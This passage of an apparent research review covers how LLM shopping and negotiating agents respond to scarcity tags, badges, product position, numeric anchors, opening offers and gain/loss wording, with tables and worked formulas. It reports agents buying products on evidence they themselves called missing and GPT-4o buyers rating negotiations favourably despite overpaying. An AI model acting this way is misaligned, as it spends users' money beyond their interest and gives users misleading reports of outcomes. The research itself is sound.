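In an invented example, an agent picks the "limited edition" bouquet in 62 percent of trials when it costs 8 percent more than its rival, and in 42 percent when it costs 12 percent more. The label's price-equivalent is the premium at which the agent would pick the bouquet half the time. Linear interpolation puts it at 8 + (0.62 − 0.50) / (0.62 − 0.42) × 4 = 10.4 percent. If the rival costs $50, the label offsets a price difference of $5.20.

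Buecheler and colleagues tested the full set of sentences on GPT-4o. The table shows some of the results for headphones.

| Content of the added sentence | Share of choices at equal price | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Only a few are left in stock | 95% | 1.6% |
| Each unit has a printed serial number | 99% | 2.0% |
| Over 1,000 customers chose it | 70% | 1.3% |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% |
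| Audio experts recommend it | 100% | 19.8% |
| Top best seller, over 100,000 customers | 100% | 21.4% |
| 9 out of 10 buyers keep it (rival: 1 out of 10 returns it) | 72% | 22.3% |

GPT-4o used low stock to break ties between equally priced products but almost never paid more because of it. At equal prices, the scarcity message had almost as much effect as the claim about 10,000 customers. But on $130 headphones, scarcity offset a price difference of only about $2, compared with about $17 for the customer claim. For coffee machines, scarcity offset a nearly identical share of the price, 1.5 percent.

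GPT-4o favoured the product with a printed serial number at least as strongly as the one that was running out. In both conditions the rival product had no extra sentence, so almost any additional detail might have broken the tie. GPT-4o's 95 percent rate therefore doesn't show that scarcity itself swayed its choice.

The gain/loss wording won less often than scarcity at equal prices but had a much higher price-equivalent. Its share of choices started at 72 percent and fell slowly as the price rose. Without a cue, a 2 percent price difference between two identical products was enough to make GPT-4o choose the cheaper one in 98 percent of trials. Ranking cues by their success at equal prices would therefore put scarcity above the gain/loss wording, even though the gain/loss wording could cost a user about 14 times as much.

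The relevance of an endorsement also mattered. For a coffee machine, a recommendation from audio experts had a price-equivalent of 1.9 percent, compared with 21.6 percent for one from coffee experts. GPT-4o was evidently using some of the endorsement's meaning. The price-equivalent combines the effects of reasonable use of such information and mere persuasion. This matters less for the scarcity message, because its effect was so small.

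### Scarcity across models

The other models varied widely. The next table includes Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. The last column gives the share of trials without a cue in which a model picked the more expensive of two identical products priced 10 percent apart.

| Model | Picked scarce product at equal price | Picked product with serial number at equal price | Price-equivalent of scarcity | Price-equivalent of 10,000-customer claim | Picked dearer identical product |
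|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 99% | 1.6% | 12.9% | 1% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 88% | 50% | 1.7% | 10.4% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 42% | zero or less | 1.8% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 50% | 0.0% | 9.8% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 50% | 0.0% | 13.4% | 0% |
| Nova Micro | 65% | 53% | 1.2% | over 110% | 44% |
| Jev | 59% | 55% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 0% |

GPT-4o Mini showed the clearest preference for scarcity. It showed no preference based on the serial number but picked the low-stock product in 88 percent of trials. Even so, a price difference of 1.7 percent was enough to cancel the preference for low stock.

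Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the product with the scarcity message only 19 percent of the time, so the message still influenced its choice by steering it away from that product. A shop that honestly reported low stock could lose sales to a rival that didn't mention its stock, and the user could end up with a worse product. Buecheler and colleagues tested only higher prices for the product with the message, so they do not know how large a discount would have offset this effect.

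Price-equivalents cannot rank the models by susceptibility, because they combine the pull of a cue with the model's sensitivity to price. Under a simple model of choice:

price-equivalent = pull of the cue / sensitivity to price

Expressing a label's effect as an equivalent price difference makes agents that respond less to price look more susceptible. Suppose a label raises two agents' preference for a product by 2 units, and each extra percent of price lowers it by 0.5 units for one agent and 0.2 for the other. The label then offsets a price increase of 4 percent for the first agent and 10 percent for the second, so the second looks more than twice as susceptible even though the label affects both equally. Nova Micro is an extreme example. It still favoured the product with the customer claim at more than double the price, but it also hardly responded to price differences between identical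 products.

The results also depend on product order. GPT-4o would accept a price 6.1 percent higher for the scarce product when it came first, but 0.9 percent higher when it came second. When two identical products had no cue, GPT-4o would accept a price about 1 percent higher for the first one, and GPT-4o Mini 14 percent higher. A shop that controls the order of its products could influence GPT-4o Mini far more through that order than through this low-stock message.

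The main experiment tested one scarcity sentence, and stronger wording might work better. A smaller test with GPT-4o gives some evidence against this. For five pairs of headphones, Buecheler and colleagues compared nine sentences, including "Only 5 left in stock" and a warning that the product had almost sold out. An expert endorsement had the highest price-equivalent for every pair. The researchers also combined a scarcity message with endorsements and customer claims and detected no extra effect from the combinations, but with only six pairs they could easily have missed a moderate one.

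The exact percentages are uncertain. The price-equivalent of the 10,000-customer claim ranged from 10 percent for one pair to more than 26 percent for another, and its average ranged from 10.2 to 17.7 percent depending on the wording of the request to the model. The price-equivalent of scarcity for GPT-4o was low and more stable, staying between 1.5 and 1.7 percent whichever pair the researchers left out.

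The test had no matched human baseline, so the results do not show that people would pay more for scarcity than these agents did. Most of the results came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and none of the models tested was at the frontier by the end of 2026. The agents also had to choose between two short product descriptions, without the searching and reading that an agent does in a shop.

### A low-stock tag among eight products

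In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested scarcity tags on a page that also gave agents other reasons to choose one product over another. They showed three models screenshots of a mock shop with eight products in two rows of four. They randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and randomly added tags, including one that said only one to five units remained. Each model saw 500 versions of the page for each of eight types of product, from toothpaste to washing machines.

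The researchers fitted a standard model of choice, in which each product has a score that depends on its features:

P(choose product *j*) = exp(score of *j*) / sum of exp(score) over all eight products

If a feature adds β to a product's score, it multiplies the odds of choosing that product by exp(β). For GPT-4.1, the low-stock tag had a β of −0.105, so it multiplied the odds by 0.90. A product with a 10 percent chance of being chosen has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. The tag lowers those odds to 0.100, or a 9.1 percent chance. The table applies the same calculation to other features and models.

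| Change to a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-stock tag | 9.3% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |

The low-stock tag did not make any of the models more likely to choose a product. Its effect on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 was too small to distinguish from zero, and it clearly made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to choose the tagged product. When a plain text list of products replaced the screenshot, the tag reduced a 10 percent chance of being chosen to about 5.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.0 percent for GPT-4.1.

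These results are more consistent with those of Buecheler and colleagues than they may seem. A low-stock message can break a tie between two identical products, but ties are rare among eight products that differ in price, ratings and reviews, so any tendency to avoid low-stock products can affect the choice more. Neither team determined why some models avoided these products. The models may treat the message as a sales tactic or as a warning that the order might fail.

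The "Overall Pick" badge had a far larger effect. Allouah and colleagues used their fitted model to estimate how much a seller with the badge could raise the price without losing sales. The estimates were 65 percent for GPT-4.1, 92 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 138 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The highest figure is an extrapolation, because few products in the experiment were listed at more than double their usual price. The agents may have been reasonable to follow the badge, because they could not have known that the researchers assigned it at random.

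Agents have less reason to treat a product's position on the page as useful information, although a real shop might list better products first. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to one of the two middle places in the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 five times as likely to select it. GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column, and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to choose products towards the right. In Cherep and colleagues' matched pairs, most models with a position effect favoured the product they viewed second. An agent's preferred position evidently depends on both the model and the layout.

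Position effects were also hard to remove. When Allouah and colleagues told the agents not to let position influence them, the top row's advantage barely changed for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. It shrank for Gemini 2.5 Flash but did not disappear. The update from the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to the official release had a larger effect than the instruction, changing a slight preference for the bottom row into a preference for the top one.

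Adding a sentence that said the user was price sensitive reduced the effect of the "Overall Pick" badge more. Price became three to six times as important in the fitted model, and the badge then had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 and only a small one on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cherep and colleagues found a similar switch in a different shop with a different cue.

To check whether agents noticed small advantages, Allouah and colleagues also offered them eight products that were identical except that one cost 1 percent less. GPT-4o failed to choose it in about 26 percent of trials, GPT-4.1 in 9 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 in 0.5 percent. In some failures, the agent explained its choice as if all the products were identical, and in others it dismissed the lower price as a temporary discount or a display error. When Buecheler and colleagues gave GPT-4o two text descriptions, it rarely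 missed a 2 percent price difference, but that precision may not carry over to a screenshot of a full page.

### When the agent can decide not to buy

All these experiments required the agent to pick something, so they did not test the main purpose of a deadline, which is to stop a buyer from waiting, checking or looking elsewhere. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) gave agents a single product and let them buy it, ask the user first or decline. It tested 16 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are newer than most of the models above.

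Each case described a shopper with a particular concern, such as whether clothes would fit. The product information settled the concern, gave conflicting evidence or didn't address it. In some cases the researchers also stated that stock was low and likely to sell out. They varied the user's instructions in five steps, from asking the agent to check whenever it had any doubt to telling it to "just buy the best match" and not bother the user.

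When a product was low in stock and there was no information on the shopper's concern, the models never bought it under the most cautious instructions but bought it in 42 percent of cases under the most permissive. Low stock accounted for part of that 42 percent, as it raised purchases on weak evidence by an average of 12 percentage points across the models and by 40 points in the most affected model.

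The models differed widely. Under the most permissive instructions, the Gemini 2.5 and 3.1 models declined at least 90 percent of these purchases, while GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini and Qwen3-Next-80B declined none. Low stock cannot raise the purchase rate of a model that already buys every time under permissive instructions, so the average may understate how readily the more cautious models respond.

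Shimizu and colleagues compared the models with 15 people, who imagined being the shopper and said how far they would let an agent go without asking them. The people became more cautious when low stock accompanied weak evidence, whereas the models became more willing to buy. But the people were judging what to permit an agent to do, not shopping under pressure themselves, and they often disagreed. The comparison therefore does not show how they would react to a low-stock warning at a real checkout.

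Buying quickly can be sensible when an item is about to sell out, particularly if the user has asked not to be disturbed. It is harder to justify when nothing on the page indicates that the item will fit, because low stock is not evidence of fit. Yet in 60 percent of all purchases on weak evidence, the same model had reported that the evidence was missing or conflicting.

The experiment also shows that preferences don't always act as switches. The models bought freely as the price approached the user's stated limit and almost never bought when it was 20 percent over, so the explicit limit worked like a rule. But they still bought the product in 89 percent of cases when its description said it was a poor match for the user's taste.

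Shimizu and colleagues presented the facts in a short, labelled summary, with availability on its own line, so the 12-point increase came from a plain statement that stock was low. A retailer's countdown clock is more conspicuous than this, and the urgency pop-ups in DECEPTICON, a benchmark of manipulative web pages, also interrupt the agent's task.

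## Do irrelevant numbers pull a model's estimates and offers?

An irrelevant number can pull a language model's estimate towards it, by an amount that depends on how the prompt presents the number. Many models shift about as much as people do when researchers first ask whether the answer is higher or lower than the number, but the shift is usually smaller if researchers present the number as the result of a slot machine. In price negotiations between agents, a high opening offer greatly raises the final price, although the offer also contains real information about the seller.

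### The anchoring index

The usual measure of this pull comes from Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*. They first had a calibration group estimate a set of quantities without any anchor. They then set a low anchor at the 15th percentile of those estimates and a high anchor at the 85th. Other participants judged whether the true value was higher or lower than one of the anchors before giving their own estimate. The anchoring index compares the estimates that follow the two anchors:

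anchoring index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

In an invented example, one group is asked whether a botanical garden has more or fewer than 100 kinds of tulip, and another group is asked the same about 900. Their median estimates of the actual number are 350 and 550, so the index is (550 − 350) / (900 − 100) = 0.25. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and 1 means the median estimates were as far apart as the anchors.

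*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) uses an index of about 0.49 as the benchmark for people, but the index varies widely between questions. For the length of the Mississippi, Jacowitz and Kahneman used anchors of 70 and 2,000 miles and got median estimates of 300 and 1,500 miles, which gives an index of 0.62. The results of the 1974 wheel-of-fortune experiment give 0.36.

The index measures how far an anchor moves estimates, not whether it makes them less accurate. Without an anchor, the median estimate of the Mississippi's length was 800 miles. The river is about 2,300 miles long, so the high anchor improved people's estimates.

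### Estimates after a higher-or-lower question

Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, gave the same anchoring question to ChatGPT and to people. After an anchor between 10 and 20, the average estimate was 20.8 for ChatGPT and 22.5 for people. After an anchor between 100 and 200, the averages were 106.0 and 80.5, though this difference could be due to chance. In contrast, Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, reused questions from an earlier experiment with people and found that anchors affected GPT-4 less than they had affected people. GPT-4's average anchoring index was about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for people.

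Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*. They used an AI model to draft 100 questions, called SynAnchors, and kept ones whose answers common models were unlikely to know. Sixty of the questions have two steps. For example, the researchers first ask whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and the model replies "Higher" or "Lower". They then ask how many fjords there are. They asked most models each question 100 times with a low anchor and 100 times with a high one. They counted an effect as clear when the difference was statistically significant and the index was above 0.4.

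The other 40 questions have one step, in which the prompt opens with an unrelated sentence, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114", and then asks for something like the weight of a pelican. An effect counts as clear here if the answers differed significantly from those given without the sentence, and by more than 20 percent on average. The table shows seven of the 11 models.

| Model | Average index, two-step questions | Two-step questions with a clear effect | One-step questions with a clear effect |
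|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 48% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.61 | 63% | 34% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B (thinking mode) | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |

Huang and colleagues put the human index at 0.4 to 0.6 and conclude that most of the models are anchored at least as strongly as people. This is true of six of the 11 models, but four of those are within the human range and only two exceed it. The other five fall below it.

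The method also tends to overstate the models' scores. It drops the minus sign when a model's estimates move in the wrong direction, so a reversal raises the average instead of lowering it. The one-step measure similarly counts any change in the answer, even one away from the number on the slot machine. It also counts the ordinary variation between two answers to the same question, which may be why the smallest models score so high.

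Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, avoided variation between answers by reading a model's probabilities directly. The prompts followed the wheel-of-fortune experiment but asked about other groups of countries, such as the share of United Nations members that are in Asia. For each prompt, Valencia-Clavijo calculated how likely the model was to give each answer from 0 to 100 percent, then took the average weighted by those probabilities:

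expected estimate = 0 × P(0%) + 1 × P(1%) + … + 100 × P(100%)

Across six small open models, the typical gap between estimates made after an anchor of 10 and after an anchor of 65 was 7.2 percentage points, compared with 20 points for people in 1974. Dividing each gap by the 55 points between the anchors gives indices of about 0.13 and 0.36. The comparison is loose because the human figure comes from a single question. Results also varied a lot between models. Gemma 2B's estimates shifted strongly towards the anchor, while Llama 2 7B's sometimes moved away from it. The six models range from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B, and none is capable enough to work well as a shopping agent.

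A model's confidence in its answer also affects its response to an anchor. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) describe earlier work by Owusu and Feldman, who found that a model can resist an anchor when it is confident in a wrong answer. They also found that models with low confidence, whose probabilities are spread over many alternatives, remain susceptible even when they are accurate. Bose found an extreme version of this pattern in one model, which ignored anchors on known facts and followed them almost completely on invented quantities.

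A sensible estimator would also give more weight to an outside number when it was unsure, so greater anchoring at low confidence is consistent with both a bias and a reasonable use of hints.

### Is the number a reasonable hint?

Because people may take a number in a question as a hint, some researchers use numbers that are obviously unrelated to the answer. *Incorporating the Irrelevant* (Chapman and Johnson, 2000) describes a study in which participants formed an anchor from their own phone numbers before estimating the year Attila the Hun was defeated.

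Models have at least as much reason as people do to treat a number as a hint, since users mostly include things in a prompt that they want the model to use. A model asked whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords could reasonably infer that the true number is in the thousands. The anchoring index from a two-step question may therefore partly measure how much the model relies on information from the user.

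Researchers can test this by keeping the number the same and changing only its description. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, whose main subject is whether asking for several estimates helps, sets out a careful design for doing so. Each question has a low anchor, the true value divided by 1.5, and a high anchor, the true value multiplied by 1.5. In one version the prompt attributes the number to an unrelated random-number generator, and in the other to a reliable reference source. Jhang calculates an index for each version, using logarithms so that large and small quantities count equally:

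index = ln(estimate after high anchor / estimate after low anchor) / ln(high anchor / low anchor)

selectivity = index for reliable source − index for random number

Suppose a river is 900 kilometres long, which gives anchors of 600 and 1,350. A model estimates 880 and 920 kilometres when the anchors are described as random, and 700 and 1,200 when they are described as reliable. The indices are 0.05 and 0.66, so selectivity is about 0.61. The model's estimates shift substantially only when there is reason to rely on the anchors. An index of 0.66 in both versions would be much better evidence of a bias. Low selectivity is not always a fault, because a model that can already recall the river's length can reasonably ignore both anchors.

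Lou and Sun's results suggest that GPT models distinguish between sources. Hints presented as expert opinions moved their estimates, while irrelevant hints had no consistent effect. The SynAnchors results are similar for GPT-4o, which showed a clear effect on 37 percent of the two-step questions but only 13 percent of those with an unrelated number. This comparison is weaker evidence because the two sets used different questions and different definitions of a clear effect.

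However, plainly random numbers do shift some models' answers. Owusu and colleagues turned 100 questions from earlier anchoring experiments into multiple-choice questions, each with nine possible answers that included the true value and both anchors. Each question followed a sentence about a slot machine that contained either a number or, in the control version, a string of Xs of the same length. They averaged the results over 20 random orders of the answers to cancel out any preference for a letter or position.

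The table shows how far the expected answer moved from the control, as a percentage of the range of possible answers. Base models have only been pretrained on large amounts of text, while instruct models have then been trained to follow instructions.

| Model | After low number | After high number | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | −11.2 | +13.4 | 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruct | −14.1 | +20.2 | 34.3 |
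| Llama 3.1 8B, base | −3.5 | +4.2 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | −6.3 | +2.3 | 8.6 |

Because the possible answers span the range between the anchors, the total gap is roughly comparable to an anchoring index. By that measure, the instruct versions of Qwen and Llama score about 0.34 and 0.09, respectively. A number from a slot machine is not evidence about a question of fact, so these shifts are hard to defend as a sensible use of information.

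The number on the slot machine was also one of the nine answers, and a model might favour an answer just because the same number appears earlier in the prompt. The effect also depended on how many answers were available. The instruct version of Qwen moved towards both anchors on 66 percent of questions when it had nine answers to choose from, but on only 2 percent when it had two. With two answers, a high number on average pushed it strongly towards the lower answer. Results from a list of nine numbers may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent chooses between two products.

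The evidence on how people respond to random numbers is also mixed. Chapman and Johnson report significant anchoring even among participants who said the number was uninformative. But Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) rolled dice in front of 79 students and found that the result had no effect on the prices at which the students would sell goods. So a model whose estimates or offers shift with a slot machine's number could be less rational than people in some settings and much like them in others.

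### Opening offers in negotiations

An agent that haggles over a price can lose its user money. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models negotiate over 161 items from online classified advertisements, with a target price for each buyer and seller. They ran 322 negotiations per condition. In the baseline condition, neither side had instructions about anchoring. In another, the researchers told the seller to open above its target price. In a third, they also told the buyer that the seller was doing this.

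Takenami and colleagues report the outcomes as utilities, which can be converted into positions between the two target prices:

position of final price = 0.3 + 0.7 × seller's utility

A position of 0 percent means the seller accepted the buyer's target price, and 100 percent means the buyer paid the seller's target price. Both sides used the same model.

| Model | Baseline | Seller opens high | Seller opens high, buyer warned |
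|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 56% | 94% | 85% |
| Llama 3 70B | 41% | 85% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 69% | 97% | 83% |

When the opening offer was high, GPT-4o buyers gave up almost all of the difference between the two targets. Warning the buyer moved the price closer to the baseline in all four cases, but never all the way back.

These are large effects, but anchoring may not explain all of them. An opening offer is relevant information, because the buyer doesn't know the lowest price the seller would accept, and a high offer is some evidence that this price is high. The instruction may also have made the seller tougher in general. In one negotiation over an apartment, the two sides had targets of $1,530 and $2,550. The baseline seller opened at $2,550 and settled for $2,150, while the seller with the anchoring instruction opened at $2,750 and settled for $2,450.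 The opening offer was $200 higher and the final price was $300 higher, partly because the seller conceded less afterwards.

A simple bargaining habit can also produce the pattern. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, found that final prices between GPT-4 agents tended to rise with the first proposal. They also found that both sides tended to split the difference, so that each new proposal was close to the average of the previous two. If agents did this exactly, the price would settle at:

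final price = (first offer + 2 × first counteroffer) / 3

Suppose a florist's agent opens at $60 for a bouquet and the buyer's agent counters with $30. If they then take turns moving halfway to the other's latest offer, the florist's agent drops to $45, the buyer's agent rises to $37.50, and the price eventually settles at $40. If the florist's agent opens at $90 and the counteroffer is still $30, the price settles at $50. The price rises by a third of the increase in the opening offer, even though the buyer's agent has not changed its estimate of what the bouquet is worth. The user overpays by the same amount whether the extra $10 comes from a shifted estimate or from the bargaining strategy, but here a developer would need to change the strategy, because making the agent's estimates resistant to anchors would not help.

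*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports a test in which GPT and Gemini models negotiated the price of a camera. Lowering the starting price from $550 to $520 led to cheaper deals, and prices were lower still when the buyer made the first offer. Some smaller models bargained erratically. For example, GPT-4o Mini sometimes followed an offer with a lower one when it was the buyer.

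Takenami and colleagues also tried buyers that reason at length before replying. OpenAI's o1 paid less than GPT-4o in every condition, but without a warning, the seller's high opening offer raised both models' prices by about the same amount. The high offer raised the price paid by QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, by about 18 percent of the distance between the targets, compared with about 28 percent for Qwen2.5. Once warned, QwQ paid no more than in the baseline, but o1 still paid somewhat more.

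After each negotiation, both agents filled in a satisfaction questionnaire designed for people. In 32 of the 50 cases the researchers examined, GPT-4o buyers gave higher ratings when the seller opened with a high price, even though they agreed to pay more. Takenami and colleagues suggest that bargaining down from a high price resembles a success. An agent's report that a negotiation went well is poor evidence that its user got a good price.

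### What happens inside the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, it has an internal state for every token, which is a long list of numbers. Researchers use activation patching to find out which of these states affect an answer. They run the model on a prompt with the anchor and save its internal states. They then run it without the anchor and record the answer. They repeat this second run, but replace one internal state with the saved copy. If the answer moves towards the anchored one, that state carries part of the anchor's effect. Repeating this for many tokens and layers shows where in the model the effect occurs.

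Huang and colleagues used this method on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, with ten questions on which the model had already shown anchoring. The states for the anchor and for the words "higher" and "lower" affected the answer only before the middle layers, and no more than the states for the words naming the subject of the question. The states for the model's own reply of "Higher" or "Lower" had almost no effect, which counts against the idea that the model is merely staying consistent with its first answer.

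Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is "shallow", meaning that it happens early in the model's processing. But the same map could also arise because models copy information from one token's state to another's as they process a prompt. Once the anchor's influence has reached the place where the answer forms, changing the state where it started no longer has any effect, even though the influence may continue through the later layers at a different token.

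Owusu and colleagues looked at connections as well as individual states. They treated the model as a network of components. Some are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and others are blocks that process each token separately. Testing every connection by patching would take far too many runs, so they used an approximation called attribution patching:

estimated effect ≈ (change in the signal caused by the anchor) × (sensitivity of the answer to that signal)

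The researchers measured the answer as the model's score for the correct option minus its score for the option that matches the anchor. A smaller margin means that the anchor's option now scores higher relative to the correct one.

The researchers then checked whether the highest-ranked connections really accounted for the effect. They kept those connections as they were in the run without a number and gave everything else its values from the anchored run:

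share recovered = (margin with selected connections kept − anchored margin) / (unanchored margin − anchored margin)

Suppose the margin is 5 without the number and 2 with it. If keeping the selected connections restores it to 4.7, those connections account for (4.7 − 2) / (5 − 2) = 90 percent of the effect. Owusu and colleagues repeated this with selections of different sizes and averaged the results into a score between 0 and 1. With their best method, connections scored between 0.92 and 0.97, while whole components scored between 0.60 and 0.71.

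A few "biased" components are therefore unlikely to produce the anchoring effect by themselves. The higher score for connections isn't evidence of anything specific to anchoring. Connections are smaller units than components, so researchers can select them more precisely, and they tend to do better in studies of other behaviours too.

The location of the effect also varied between models. In Llama, the important connections started mostly in the earlier layers, consistent with the results of Huang and colleagues. In Qwen, they were mostly in the middle and later layers, so anchoring does not always depend mainly on early layers. Within each model, the effects of low and high numbers depended on much the same connections. About two thirds of the top 5 percent of connections were the same for both, and those selected for low numbers worked almost as well for high ones.

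Selections of connections transferred less well between the base and instruct versions of a model. For low numbers, the top 5 percent of connections in the base version of Qwen recovered 92 percent of the anchoring effect when they were ranked using that version, but 29 percent when they were ranked using the instruct version. A developer who blocked anchoring inside one version of a model would have to check that the fix still worked after further training.

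These experiments show that changing certain internal signals can largely undo the effect on a multiple-choice answer. They don't explain why a number from a slot machine influences the model. The control replaced the number with Xs, so the selected connections may pass on the effect of any number in a prompt, including one the user wants the model to rely on. Blocking them could then make an agent worse at using a stated budget or a real price. Repeating the analysis with Jhang's paired descriptions would show whether a random number and a trusted one affect the answer through the same connections.

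## Does wording the same facts as gains or losses change a model's choice?

It often does. Models that answer without reasoning first usually choose a guaranteed outcome more often when the prompt describes it as lives saved than when it describes it as deaths. The evidence on models that do reason first is mixed. Researchers also use "framing" for questions that suggest a wrong answer and for emotional stories added to a case. Suggestive questions mislead many models, but emotional stories barely affect decisions that follow from explicit rules.

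### One outbreak in two wordings

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) used a close variant of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, in which an outbreak is expected to affect 600 people.

| | Gain wording | Loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 200 people are saved for certain | 400 people will die for certain |
| Risky option | A 1-in-3 chance that all 600 live, otherwise none do | A 1-in-3 chance that nobody dies, otherwise all 600 do |

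If everyone who is not saved dies, the two columns describe the same outcomes:

deaths = 600 − people saved

The options also save the same number of people on average, because a third of 600 is 200. A person can reasonably prefer either certainty or the gamble, but has little reason to switch when only the wording changes. One possible reason is that "200 people are saved" does not strictly imply that the other 400 die. A reader who takes it to mean "at least 200" has a reason to prefer the safe option only under the gain wording.

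The researchers wrote three more problems of this kind, about a reserve fund, storm damage and a wildfire, and presented all four in both gain and loss wording. In some conditions, the model could open up to two, three or four of seven information cards before choosing, on topics such as cost, timing and the worst case. The gap in the table is the percentage of safe choices under gain wording minus the percentage under loss wording.

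| Model | Safe choices without cards, gain / loss | Gap without cards | Gap with 2 cards | Gap with 3 cards | Gap with 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 83% / 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

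Without cards, the wording moved every model's choices in the direction typical of people. Some gaps between the gain and loss versions were larger than the 50-point swing in the original human experiment, and others were smaller. When the researchers paraphrased the problems without changing the numbers or the gain or loss wording, the gap without cards varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. One pair of prompts is therefore a poor measure of a model's susceptibility.

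### Does reading more weaken the effect?

With cards, the gap was smaller in 17 of 18 combinations of model and card limit. Chandramouli and Gernand considered gaps of up to 10 points too small to matter much in practice, and required the whole 95 percent confidence interval to lie within that range. Only GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 235B with two met this requirement. Six other combinations had gaps below 10 points, but their confidence intervals extended beyond the range. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o Mini still had gaps of 28 to 66 points at every card limit.

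The smaller gaps do not show that information made the models less sensitive to wording. Most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble, such as side effects or a later start. The models already chose the safe option almost every time under gain wording, so a push towards safety could only raise the number of safe choices under loss wording, which alone would narrow the gap. The prompts also differed, since models answered in two steps with cards and in one step without them.

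The comparison between two and four cards avoids the second problem. The gap fell by 7 to 13 points in four models but grew by 8 points in Qwen3 235B and by 30 in GPT-4o Mini, so more reading evidently doesn't reduce the gap in every model.

For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the gap that remained with cards came from the outbreak described in terms of deaths. Without the outbreak problem, their gaps were at most 3 points. These models may be reacting to the mention of deaths or repeating a pattern from a famous problem, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

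Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the four original problems to 198 students at Penn State University. When students had opened no cards or only one, they chose the safe option 69 percent of the time under gain wording and 49 percent under loss wording. When they had opened more cards, their choices showed no clear difference. But the students always saw the outbreak and the fund first, worded as gains, and then the storm and the wildfire, worded as losses, so the difference could come from the topic or the order as well as from the wording.

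The students also chose how many cards to open, and they opened fewer in the later problems. Those who read more may have been more interested or less tired. The student data therefore cannot show that reading reduces framing effects in people, and they are not a matched baseline for the models.

### Advice based on a reworded probability

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested whether a model's advice changes when the user mentions the chance of failure instead of the chance of success. They wrote 240 scenarios about medical treatment, investments, careers and legal claims. One version of a prompt might give a 60 percent chance of a good outcome, and another a 40 percent chance of not getting it. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" when asked about the proposed action.

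The answer changed in 32.4 percent of 6,644 comparisons, but switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63 percent. The most common change, in 1,301 cases, was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording. In another 681, "yes" became "uncertain". So in about 92 percent of the changes, mentioning failure made the advice one step more negative. If an agent must either proceed or stop, one step could decide which it does.

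Random variation explains little of the difference between the two wordings. In a follow-up with three models and more conversational prompts, answers to the two wordings differed 34 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for two answers to the same prompt. When the researchers stated both probabilities in every prompt, the wording changed the advice in 6.7 percent of cases, about the level of random variation.

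A user who writes about failure may be more worried than one who writes about success, and a human adviser might reasonably respond to that. But the models had no other information about the user, and an adviser who noticed the worry could ask about it. Zhang and colleagues did not measure which advice was better, so their results show that the advice was inconsistent but not that the more cautious version was wrong.

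### Are reasoning models immune?

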